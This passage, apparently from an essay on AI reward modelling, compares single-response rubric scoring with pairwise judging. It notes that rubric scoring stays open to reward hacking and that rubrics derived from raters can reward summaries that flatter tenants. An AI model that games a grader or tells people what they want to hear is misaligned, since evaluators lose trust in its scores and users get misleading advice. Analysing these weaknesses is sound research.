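But the lawyer has to write the criteria before seeing the drafts and can't foresee every mistake or trick. *Open Rubric System* warns that scoring responses one at a time against a rubric remains open to reward hacking. It proposes comparing two responses using criteria adapted to the pair and governed by a general set of principles. The judge can then respond to a flaw that appears in only one draft, provided it notices the flaw.

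Deriving the rubric from raters' comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because the check in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tests whether a rubric reproduces the raters' choice. If raters preferred summaries that told tenants what they wanted to hear, a criterion such as "supports the reader's plans" would pass.
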